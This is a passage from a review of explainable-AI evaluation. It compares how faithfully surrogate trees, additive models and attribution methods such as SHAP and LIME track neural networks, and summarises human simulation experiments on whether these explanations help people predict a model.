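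These scores allow a rough estimate of fidelity, though only indirectly. If a surrogate's departures from the network are unrelated to the network's own errors, the surrogate's squared error is the network's squared error plus the square of the surrogate's error relative to the network. For bicycle rentals, the tree's error relative to the network is then √(0.60² − 0.38²), or about 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.90 for the additive surrogate, close to the 0.92 in the workshop paper. So the tree was probably about twice as close to the network on this dataset.

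That tree must have been very large, though. A tree of depth six, with 64 leaves, still had an error of 1.0 on the true labels, no better than the additive surrogate, and Tan and colleagues describe it as hard to read even on a screen. The largest tree that was readable on a sheet of letter paper had a depth of four and an error of 1.16. An additive model limited to the same five features was also readable and slightly more accurate, with an error of 1.07.

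Better extraction can make a tree more faithful without making it larger. In 2017, Bastani and colleagues compared their active-sampling algorithm with CART, a standard way of growing trees, on a range of target models. Five of these were neural networks:

| Network's task | Measure | Active sampling | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
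| Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car mileage | Mean squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Mean squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The F1 score combines the share of the tree's positives that the network also labels positive with the share of the network's positives that the tree also labels positive. A perfect match scores 1. Active sampling scored higher every time, but mostly by a little, and the datasets were small. The prostate data covered only 97 patients, so the difference there amounts to very few decisions.

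Networks can also be harder to copy than other models. For student grades, the tree's mean squared error was 0.40 when it copied a random forest, which is itself made of trees, and more than ten times that when it copied the network. The earlier stability result, in which two thirds of the nodes matched between repeated extractions, came from a random forest, so trees extracted from networks may be less stable.

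### Attributions as predictive models

Newer comparisons predict outputs from attributions without first averaging them into curves. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) explains two inputs and builds a third by taking each feature at random from one or the other. It then predicts the output for this third input by adding up the scores of the chosen features.

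For f(a, b) = 2a + b + 4ab, suppose the program has the SHAP values for (1,1) and (0,0) and has to predict f(1,0). It adds a's score at (1,1), which is 2.5, and b's score at (0,0), which is −1, to the mean of 2.5. This gives 4, but the true output is 2. With only the scores for (1,1), the program would predict 5, so adding the scores for (0,0) helps, but the additive surrogate's prediction of 3 is still closer.

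Xu and colleagues' own method, iSHAP, deals with interactions by putting features that interact into one group with a single score. With all outputs measured from the mean, it looks for the grouping that minimises

(f(x) − Σ v(S))² + λ × (number of pairs of features that share a group)

where the sum runs over the groups S, and λ is the price of each pair. At (1,1), knowing a alone raises the expected output by 2, knowing b alone raises it by 1.5, and knowing both raises it by 4.5. Separate groups therefore miss the output by 1, which gives a squared error of 1. A joint group has no error but costs λ, so iSHAP joins a and b if λ is below 1.

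Xu and colleagues ran the test on seven datasets and five kinds of model, including neural networks, and iSHAP did best on every dataset. On credit data, it reached an R² of 0.9, while SHAP, LIME and NSHAP reached only 0.6 to 0.7. NSHAP scores every subset of features, and it gave 751 non-zero scores for one bicycle-rental prediction. The results suggest that including a few well-chosen interactions helps more than including none or all. But mixing the features of two inputs can produce off-distribution inputs. The results show that attributions can become better predictors, but not that they outperform surrogates such as distilled additive models or global trees, because the comparison included neither.

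LIME's low scores are partly due to its use of a linear model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still explains one input at a time but replaces the linear model with a neural decision tree, which learns its splits the way a network learns its weights. On Californian house prices, the local R² rose from 0.297 to 0.960. On diabetes data, the linear version scored 0.886, the neural tree 0.920 and an ordinary greedy tree only 0.562, so a tree does not always fit more closely. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also improved on LIME across all its datasets and classifiers, using flexible splines and a different way of sampling nearby inputs. These local models are more faithful because they are more like the surrogate models proposed as alternatives to attributions, but they no longer reduce to one weight per feature.

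*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a fidelity of 0.984 for LIME and 0.839 for SHAP on one neural network, but it measures fidelity by removing features, so these scores are not comparable with a surrogate's agreement with a network. They also depend on how many features are removed. The reported scores are for three features, and with 82 removed, both methods score about 0.73.

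### A close copy that predicts badly

A surrogate with high fidelity can still be a poor model of the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs:

| Model | R² against the network | R² against real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the costs | not reported | 0.78 |

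Eshbaugh argues that the surrogate misses the parts of the network's function that make the network accurate. This explains why the surrogate does worse than the network, but not why it does worse than another linear model. The network's own errors must explain that.

The direct fit is the best linear model of the real costs, and the surrogate is the best linear model of the network's outputs. If both use the same data, the difference between them is the best linear model of the network's errors. A network whose errors had no linear trend would therefore give a surrogate identical to the direct fit. As shares of the variance in real costs, the squared errors add up:

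surrogate's error (0.33) = direct fit's error (0.22) + linear part of the network's errors (0.11)

The network's total error is only 0.13. By this calculation, the surrogate could not have scored below 0.65, and it scored 0.67, so a simple linear correction would have removed most of the network's error. The calculation is only approximate if the training and test data differ, which may explain part of the gap. The result is therefore at least as much a warning about this network's fit as about surrogates. An auditor looking for the network's mistakes would want the surrogate to copy them, but someone who only wants a linear model of insurance costs would do better to fit one directly to the costs.

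Eshbaugh's other experiments give more reason to doubt surrogates. For a network trained on the function x sin(x) between −4 and 4, the linear surrogate had an R² of about zero, because the curve is symmetric and the best straight line through it is flat. In the California housing data, Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's R² relative to the network was about 0.65 in that range but only 0.29 for the lowest tenth of incomes. For the highest tenth it was again about 0.65, but there the surrogate predicted real prices better than the network did, whereas in the middle range it predicted them worse. A surrogate's fidelity score therefore doesn't indicate where the network itself can be trusted.

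### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the network completely would make the network unnecessary. Any other explanation misleads in some cases. One that agrees with the network on 90% of cases is wrong on 10%, and users who can't tell which cases those are have no reason to trust either the explanation or the network.

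Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use only features that correlate with race, not race itself.

The 90% argument is weaker than the example. The bank can run both the tree and the network on each case and withhold the tree's explanation if they disagree. This check misses cases where the tree matches the network's output for different reasons, which is the fault Rudin sees in ProPublica's model. The bank can catch some of these cases by testing the tree's advice on the network before giving it to the applicant.

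The claim that a perfect explanation would replace the network holds only for global explanations. A network of ReLU units is exactly linear within small regions of its inputs, so a linear model can match it perfectly around one applicant and be useless for the next. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, discusses surrogates that must match the target model on every input and surrogates that must match it only within a chosen region. If a readable surrogate matches the network everywhere, Rudin is right that the bank should use it instead.

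Replacing a network with its surrogate may be reasonable even when the match is imperfect. On the pneumonia and FICO data, Tan and colleagues' additive surrogates predicted the true outcomes as well as the networks did, which fits Rudin's view that complex models often have no advantage on data with meaningful features. For bicycle rentals, though, the network's error was 0.38 and the best surrogates' error was 0.60. A readable model trained directly on the rental data might do better than the surrogates, but these figures don't show that the network is unnecessary.

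Philosophers have questioned whether an explanation needs to match the network at all. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) compares methods such as LIME to idealised models in science. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that particles don't interact, but it still helps people understand why pressure rises when volume falls. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adds that human experts' stated reasons often don't match how they reached a judgement either. It argues that a doctor who can predict how a system's output responds to changes in its inputs has some causal understanding of the system, even without knowing its calculations.

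This defence needs a limit, or it would excuse any error. Drawing on the philosophy of science, Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law meets this condition at low pressure, where interactions between particles hardly matter. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution did not meet it. The model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further, so it overstated farms' share of the pollution. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance methods often fail this test as well. By the same standard, the bank's tree can leave out how confident the network is in a decision, but it must get the debt threshold right, because that threshold decides whether the applicant's next attempt succeeds.

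In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) still describe post-hoc explanations as often unfaithful and incomplete, and recommend interpretable models because their explanations are faithful by construction. But the paper's definition of faithfulness lets a lender reveal less than the whole rule, to keep competitors from copying the model. If the model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000, the lender may tell a 20-year-old applicant that the reason was an income below 5,000 and an age of 20 or under. The explanation counts as faithful because the model does refuse everyone who fits that description, but the applicant might reasonably conclude that waiting a year would help, and would then be refused again on the same income.

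## Whether attributions help people predict a model

The 20-year-old applicant's mistake is in what they infer from the explanation, so measuring the model alone could not reveal it. Researchers therefore also run simulation tests on people.

### How to build a simulation test

People can score well on such a test for the wrong reasons, and Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to rule out several of them. One is leakage, where the explanation gives away the model's output, which can happen even if the explanation never includes that output. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, imagine a bird detector whose heatmap highlights the upper half of the picture when the detector finds a bird and the lower half when it doesn't. These maps don't show what the detector responds to, but anyone who noticed the pattern would score 100%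 if the maps came with the test pictures. Hase and Bansal avoid this by explaining some inputs and testing people on others.

People can also learn a lot from examples alone, so a score needs a baseline. In the forward test, participants first study 16 inputs with their true labels and the network's predictions, but without explanations. They then put these away and predict the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next they study the same 16 examples with explanations and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds is the estimated effect of the explanations.

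Participants can also score well by guessing the true answer instead of working out what the network would predict. One of the networks predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and was right 83.5% of the time, so someone who knew everybody's income and nothing about the network would match it on 83.5% of randomly chosen people. An explanation could raise the score just by teaching participants about incomes. If it helped them guess the true answer 85% of the time instead of 70%, they would match the network 73% of the time instead of 63%, assuming their mistakes were unrelated to the network's. Hase and Bansal remove this advantage by choosing test inputs so that the network is right on exactly half of them, which means that guessing the truth matches the network half of the time, however good the guesses are.

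Participants also have to answer every item. Suppose an explanation gives a rule that applies to one input in ten, and people who use it are right on 95% of those inputs. They score 95% if they may skip the other inputs, but 54.5% on average if they have to guess them by tossing a coin. The lower score is a better measure of how much of the network's behaviour they can predict.

The counterfactual test also has two rounds. In both, participants see the true label and the network's prediction for the original input before they predict the network's output for the altered one. In the second round, they also see an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the alterations change the network's output, so someone who always answers "no change" scores 50%.

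In this design, participants see the same items in both rounds, and no group repeats the procedure without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from practice or closer attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment on image classifiers that included a control group, which trained with maps of whatever was visually striking in each picture, computed without using the classifier. These maps lowered people's accuracy at predicting the classifier, so simply seeing a heatmap does not improve predictions. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, several explanation methods brought almost no change, which suggests that practice alone didn't help much there.

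### LIME on tables and text

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates, each of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. Besides the income network, they used a network that labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME;
- anchors, the if-then rules described earlier;
- prototypes, which show the stored example that the model considers most similar to the input;
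- decision-boundary explanations, which show a series of edits that reverses the prediction;
- a combination of all four.

Before seeing any explanations, participants matched the network on 63% of text items and 71% of tabular ones. The table shows the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with 95% margins:

| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
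| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

The first two columns pool both kinds of test, and the last two pool both kinds of data. Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant at the 5% level. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 points (p = .014), and prototypes raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.53 points (p = .032).

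Both results may be due to chance. Even if no explanation had any effect, we would expect about one of 20 comparisons to reach the 5% level. If the comparisons were independent, two or more would do so about 26% of the time. They are not independent, because each response counts once by data type and once by test type, so the 26% figure is only a rough guide. A strict correction for 20 comparisons would require a p-value below .0025, and neither result meets that threshold.

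The margins of error are wide because only about four people tested each method on each kind of data. LIME's true effect on tabular data could be anything from 2 to 20 points, and halving that margin would take roughly four times as many people. The experiment also doesn't establish that LIME works better on tables than on text, because the difference between the two effects is about 10 points, with a margin of about 13.

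Neither positive result clearly shows that attribution scores themselves help people predict a model. The prototype model is a separate neural network that predicts by comparing inputs with stored examples, so its explanations do not describe an existing network. Participants shown LIME explanations received the feature weights, the intercept, the sum of the weights and the predicted output, which together make up a small linear model that they could apply to other inputs. The benefit may therefore come as much from having this local surrogate as from the scores.

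Two of the text items show when the weights help. In one, the network rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny" and "moment", the two words to which LIME gave positive weight. After seeing LIME or prototype explanations, five of six participants correctly predicted that the rating would stay positive, compared with three of six before.

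The other sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", was also rated positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the rating to negative. LIME had given every word it listed a weight below 0.04, against an intercept of 0.91, so a reader who added up the weights would have expected no change. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right, and no method improved on the first round.

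Participants' ratings did not reliably show which explanations helped them. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". On text, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.8, but raised accuracy by only one point. In the counterfactual test on tabular data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, and the range for text was similar. As Hase and Bansal note, these results don't prove that there is no relationship, but they do mean that high ratings are poor evidence that an explanation helps people predict a model.

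### SHAP and the decision boundary

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) compared LIME with SHAP, which Hase and Bansal did not test. They trained a small neural network to sort Boston homes into low, medium and high prices from five features. In a trial run, people had relied on what they knew about crime rates and the like instead of reading the explanations, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. Of the 46 participants, all with a background in data science or machine learning, 24 used LIME and 22 used SHAP.

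The first task tested whether people could apply what they had learned about feature contributions to new homes. Participants studied three homes that the network had classed as low-price, each shown with an explanation. They then answered questions about how the features of two other low-price homes affected the network's decision. They gained 2 points for each right answer and lost 1 for each wrong one. The network was confident about one of these two homes, and the other was close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

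| Method | Far from the boundary | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8.18 | 5.55 |
| LIME | 5.42 | 6.00 |

SHAP's users did significantly worse near the boundary than further away, while LIME's users scored about the same in both places. If this holds generally, it is a serious weakness of SHAP, because refused applicants who hope to change the outcome are often near the boundary. But the comparison used only one home near the boundary and one further away, so some other difference between the two homes could explain the result. SHAP also lost only its advantage over LIME near the boundary, and was not clearly worse.

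In the second task, participants predicted which class the network had given to two homes that it had misclassified. SHAP users were correct in 15 of 44 answers (34%) and LIME users in 20 of 48 (42%). Random guessing among the three classes would be correct 33% of the time. Many SHAP users named the home's true price class instead of the network's, the mistake that balanced test items are meant to expose. LIME users did better on a question about feature F1 alone, apparently because LIME's charts show a range of values for each feature, such as 0.26 to 0.36. SHAP users struggled to find the value at which F1 began to count towards another class.

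Jalali and colleagues then added explanations of misclassified homes and of homes just across the boundary. Correct answers rose to 23 of 44 with SHAP and 31 of 48 with LIME. This suggests that which examples are explained matters as much as which method is used, although participants had already answered the same questions about the same two homes. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can compare LIME with SHAP but cannot show whether either was better than no explanation.

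Some of the difficulty came from SHAP's charts, which showed long bars even when every contribution was small, so people who did not check the scale overestimated the contributions. LIME confused users because the ranges it gave for the same feature differed between homes in the same class. Better charts could fix the first problem, but the second arises because LIME explains each prediction separately.

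### Feeling that one understands

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied whether SHAP makes people overestimate how well they understand a model. The idea comes from psychology, where the *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The study's model, a random forest rather than a neural network, predicted default risk from seven features of a loan request. Participants saw a table of 16 requests with each cell coloured by its SHAP value. They could also load other requests and invent new ones to see what the model would predict.

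Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online. For each of six new requests, they chose which of five ranges the predicted risk fell in, and twice they picked the request with the highest or lowest predicted risk out of three. Random guessing would give 1.86 right answers out of eight. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned a little. This gain may not be due to SHAP, because participants could also learn by trying out invented requests, and nobody took the test without explanations.

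People also rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several points:

| Point in the study | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The SHAP values made the online group more confident, and neither writing an explanation nor taking the test changed that significantly. Their confidence ratings fell only when they saw how many answers they had got wrong, and ended lower than before they had seen any SHAP values. The supervised group, who spent longer on each step, lowered their ratings earlier, after trying to write down how the model worked. People who use SHAP at work rarely have their predictions marked, so they may not find out that they predict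 the model less well than they think.

### An idealised heatmap

Weak results might be due to inaccurate explanations, so Im and colleagues included an idealised heatmap that no real method could produce. Their network detected buses and trains in photographs. After studying 32 examples, participants with experience in machine learning had to predict whether the network's output would change when a randomly placed rectangle covering 36% of the picture was blurred. The idealised heatmap followed simple rules, so that most test pictures with the same correct answer had the same pattern of highlighting. Showing it during the test deliberately leaked information about the correct answers, to give a rough upper limit on how much a heatmap could help.

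The researchers compared it with SmoothGrad and with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions. People without heatmaps were right 56.9% of the time. The other groups scored as follows:

| Heatmap | Shown with the examples only | Shown with the examples and the test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Idealised | 54.2% | 68.1% |

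None of these differs significantly from 56.9%. The groups were very small, about six people each judging by the percentages, and the margins are around 11 points. The idealised map's best gain was 11.2 points, almost the same as the 11.25 points LIME gained on tabular data. The two studies don't contradict each other, since both are compatible with a moderate benefit, and Im and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not have detected a very small one. Their result does show that people do not reliably decode a heatmap even when it contains the answer, since a participant who had worked out the rules would have scored far above 68%.

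The participants' descriptions suggest that heatmaps can distract them. If the network had found no bus or train in the original picture, blurring did not change its answer. Of the participants without heatmaps, 83% mentioned this simple pattern, compared with 33% of those with the idealised map and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Some Grad-CAM users instead proposed elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour.

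In a separate task, people chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a picture correctly. Showing SmoothGrad maps during the test reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 48.9% (p = .010). This narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold of .0083, but it was the largest effect in the study.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Some newer experiments omit the controls that Hase and Bansal introduced. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a model's output for the same texts that the explanations described, so leakage could raise their scores. Guessing the correct answer could also raise them, because the models were right on 80% to 90% of those texts. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which proposes a new unit of attribution for images, showed 43 people a heatmap beside a masked picture and asked them what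 the object was. This measures whether people can recognise the object from the visible part, not whether they can predict the network's answer, which might be different.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) describes a pilot in which 33 participants predicted a model's decisions on photographs of birds. They were right 38.4% of the time with Grad-CAM, and 33.3%, 46.5% and 51.5% of the time with three models that explain their decisions through parts of the bird. The differences are hard to interpret because the part-based explanations belong to different models, some of which may be easier to predict. The paper also reports no score for people without explanations.

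In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether people know what SHAP leaves out. They trained a three-layer neural network on credit data and presented it as a system that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw SHAP values for individual applicants and answered ten questions, each with the option "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants could answer four from the SHAP values, such as which two features had the biggest impact on the score. The other six required information that SHAP values don't provide, such as whether the score would rise if one feature increased, or what change would raise the score to 50.

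The 54 people who had only the SHAP values and a short note about them answered 67.6% of the first kind of question correctly but recognised only 28.7% of the second kind as unanswerable, so reading the chart was not their main problem. Four of nine other people interviewed used the sign and size of a SHAP value to infer what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". But a negative SHAP value can also mean that a harmful feature is too high, and increasing it would then make the outcome worse. Bilodeau and colleagues had tested a similar inference on trained networks and found that it did little better than guessing.

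On the six questions, Xuan and colleagues counted every answer except "cannot tell" as a mistake, so these figures do not measure how often people predicted the network wrongly. A participant who guessed from common sense that more on-time payments would raise the score got no credit, even if the guess matched the network's output. The experiment measures awareness of an explanation's limits, whereas Hase and Bansal measured successful prediction, and a person can do well on one and badly on the other.

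Still, the result fits earlier results. Chromik and colleagues' online participants became more confident after seeing SHAP values, though their later predictions were only slightly better than chance. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that easily understood explanations can still lead people to infer things the explanations do not specify.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values with no explanation, using 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the reviewers more confident. This supports the concern about overconfidence but provides little evidence about simulatability, because the reviewers judged whether each case was really risky, not what the model would predict.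 The models were also logistic regression and boosted trees rather than neural networks.

None of these recent experiments compares people's predictions of a neural network with and without SHAP values while controlling for leakage and for people guessing the true answer instead of the model's. Some researchers now use language models in place of people, as in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). This makes such comparisons cheaper, but the language models may not behave like people.

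Instruction can correct part of the misreading. Xuan and colleagues let some participants question a chatbot about SHAP explanations before the test. When the chatbot pointed out which questions the SHAP values could not answer, recognition of those questions rose from 28.7% to 49.7%. When it also supplied a different explanation that did answer them, recognition rose to 65.7%. Across all the groups with a chatbot, including those who saw another kind of explanation, 77.5% of the questions people asked could not be answered from the explanation they saw. For SHAP, the most common of these questions was what an applicant could change to get a different score.

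## Whether people can predict a network from a surrogate model

SHAP's users most often asked what an applicant could change to get a different score. A surrogate tree should help answer this because it shows thresholds, but in a test by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people who had studied a tree for a network that grades wine reversed the network's decision in only 26.8% of their attempts. They did much better at forward simulation, with 74.8% of answers correct when they could see the tree.

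The experiment used two small networks with six attributes each. One sorted wines by quality from measurements such as alcohol and sulphates, and the other sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous from traits such as height and width. The researchers fitted a tree and a logistic regression to each network and recruited 340 people online. Each person worked on one dataset and had the tree, the regression's weights, or a "hybrid" that showed one or the other at random. Participants first predicted the network's output for 40 cases and learned the right answer after each. They then changed one attribute in each of 40 more cases to try to reverse the output, without feedback. They saw the surrogate in only some of the trials, which totaled more than 27,000 across all participants.

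The researchers chose the cases so that each output was equally common and each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time. Random guessing would therefore score 50%, and someone who read either surrogate perfectly would score 90% in the forward task. Matching the surrogates' fidelity separates how easy they are to read from how faithful they are, but it also removes any advantage in fidelity that one of them would have in practice.

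The design limits the results in two ways. Another 300 people failed a short comprehension test and did not take part, so the scores describe roughly the better half of those who tried. Every participant also had some surrogate to learn from, so the trials that didn't show it measure what people remembered from the surrogate and the feedback. Hase and Bansal's first round instead measured what people could do with no explanation.

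### Predicting the output

| Forward simulation | Tree visible | Tree hidden | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% | not significantly different from hidden | 72.3% |
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% | 65.6% | not significantly different from visible |

Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights suited the wine data and rules suited the mushrooms, but in the forward task, weights had a significant advantage on wine only when people worked from memory (72.3% against 63.9%). With the surrogates visible, they found no significant difference on wine, although they used a strict threshold of p < .005. On mushrooms, people who could see the tree did clearly better than people who could see the weights. The paper also cites a large 2019 experiment by Slack and colleagues, in which people found decision trees easier to work through than logistic regression.

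Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result on mushrooms. The mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, which might explain why it was easy to read but not why people did badly with the weights. The mushroom data were also less linear. That would normally make a linear surrogate less faithful, but here both surrogates matched the network equally often on the chosen cases. The nonlinearity may instead have affected what people learned from feedback, because those who adjusted their impression of the weights after each answer were fitting an additive model to a network that was not additive.

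Much of the error came from people departing from the surrogates' predictions. On mushrooms, people who could see the tree disagreed with the network in 21.3% of cases. If the tree's 90% agreement with the network also held in the trials that showed the tree, its mismatches explain at most 10 points of this, so by the error bound for surrogates, people departed from the tree in at least 11.3% of cases. The same calculation gives at least 15.2% for the wine tree and 24.4% for the mushroom weights. Some of these departures may have been deliberate, since the instructions warned that the surrogate did not always match the network.

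### How people reasoned

Before the main experiment, 24 students did similar tasks while thinking aloud. The researchers identified seven strategies:

| Task | Surrogate | Strategy | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Approximate calculation | Multiplies the main values by their weights, adds up roughly and checks the sign |
| Forward | Weights | Feature attribution | Remembers which way each attribute pushes and judges by how high its value looks |
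| Forward | Tree | Traversal | Follows the branches from the top |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Inverse calculation | Divides the distance from zero by the weight of one attribute |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Inverse feature attribution | Moves an influential attribute until the balance seems to have tipped |
| Counterfactual | Tree | Threshold crossing | Moves an attribute past a threshold, usually at the top or bottom of the path |
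| Counterfactual | Either | Availability heuristic | Repeats a change from an earlier trial |

These strategies suggest why the tree was harder to recall than to read. Someone who follows a tree from memory needs the right attribute, threshold and branch at every step. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72, and another could not always remember which attributes the tree tested. Weights are more useful than a tree when partly forgotten, because it is often enough to remember roughly which class each attribute favours. One student remembered only that width counted towards one type of mushroom and height towards the other, and predicted mainly from those two attributes.

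How much this matters depends on the user. A rejected loan applicant can keep the tree on paper, so the relevant scores are those measured with the tree visible. A loan officer who sees dozens of applications a day may soon stop looking at the tree.

The researchers estimated how well each strategy worked by building CoXAM, a computer model of a reader that chooses strategies by weighing expected accuracy against time. After they fitted it to each participant's answers, its forward accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with people's across the 12 conditions. On wine, simulated readers who went by the direction of the weights were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% for those who attempted the arithmetic. On mushrooms, arithmetic did better, at 62.7% against 52.8%. In the hybrid condition, the simulated readers favoured the tree even for wine, where going by the weights was slightly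 more accurate, because following the tree was quicker.

These figures come from simulation, so they are only hypotheses about people. If the wine result is right, a reader who tries to do the arithmetic may predict the network less accurately than one who relies on a general impression.

### Changing the decision

In the counterfactual task on the wine data, people given the weights succeeded in 43.6% of attempts, and people given the tree in 26.8%. On the mushroom data, success rates did not differ significantly between the surrogates. Random guessing would not score 50% in this task, because a person has to choose both an attribute and a new value.

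Forward simulation, or predicting an output from the weights, requires only the sign of the total, but reversing the output also requires knowing the size of the total and finding an attribute that can change enough to flip its sign. One student, with a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for height, calculated that 290/90 is a little over 3 and considered reducing the height by 4. Another set alcohol to its minimum and found that the total still did not change sign.

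A tree requires little arithmetic, because crossing the last threshold on a path usually leads to a leaf with the opposite label. But crossing it reverses the tree's decision, not necessarily the network's. The instructions asked people to change the attribute as little as possible, so people who followed them stopped just past the tree's threshold, like the refused applicant who stopped at a debt ratio of 39%. People with the tree also made smaller changes than people with weights.

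On the wine data, simulated readers who crossed a visible threshold reversed the tree's decision 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2%. The gap was smaller for inverse calculation with weights, which reversed the surrogate's decision 57.0% of the time and the network's 47.3%. Larger moves past the boundary worked better for every strategy. So the wine tree's poor score seems to have arisen partly because the tree was unfaithful to the network near its thresholds. The 90% agreement applied to the original cases and was not guaranteed for the altered ones.

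Habit may also have contributed. CoXAM estimates that people with the tree repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials. This strategy rarely worked, but they received no feedback that would have shown them so. The counterfactual task always came second, so fatigue could have lowered the scores, although practice could equally have raised them.

The experiment compared two surrogates with each other, so none of these results are evidence about SHAP. The weights in the experiment were global, unlike SHAP values. The researchers used SHAP only in a formula to predict which attribute people would choose to change, and the formula predicted this less accurately than CoXAM did.

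### Curves and trees

Tan and colleagues tested more kinds of surrogate on fewer people. They distilled their bicycle-rental network into additive curves, trees, a sparse linear model and a set of rules, and showed each of 50 people one of these. The participants were doctoral students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a course in machine learning. They all answered the same six questions. One, which resembles counterfactual simulation, was how the predicted demand at 11 o'clock changes if the temperature rises from 15 to 20.

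| | Curves, 5 features | Tree, depth 4 | Curves, 2 features | Tree, depth 2 | Linear, 2 features | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (approximate) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Calculated the change | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Described the daily peaks | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Ranked the top two features | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
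| Surrogate's error on true labels | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.47 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that practitioners made better use of additive explanations than of trees. Their results support this for describing the model but not for predicting it. All seven people with the small tree calculated the change correctly, against one of seven with the two-feature curves. Even with groups this small, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 experiments. The tree was probably easier to use because each leaf shows a number, while a reader of curves has to estimate two heights on a plot and subtract. With the larger surrogates, the tree's advantage disappeared, and the difference between 33% and 25% is one person.

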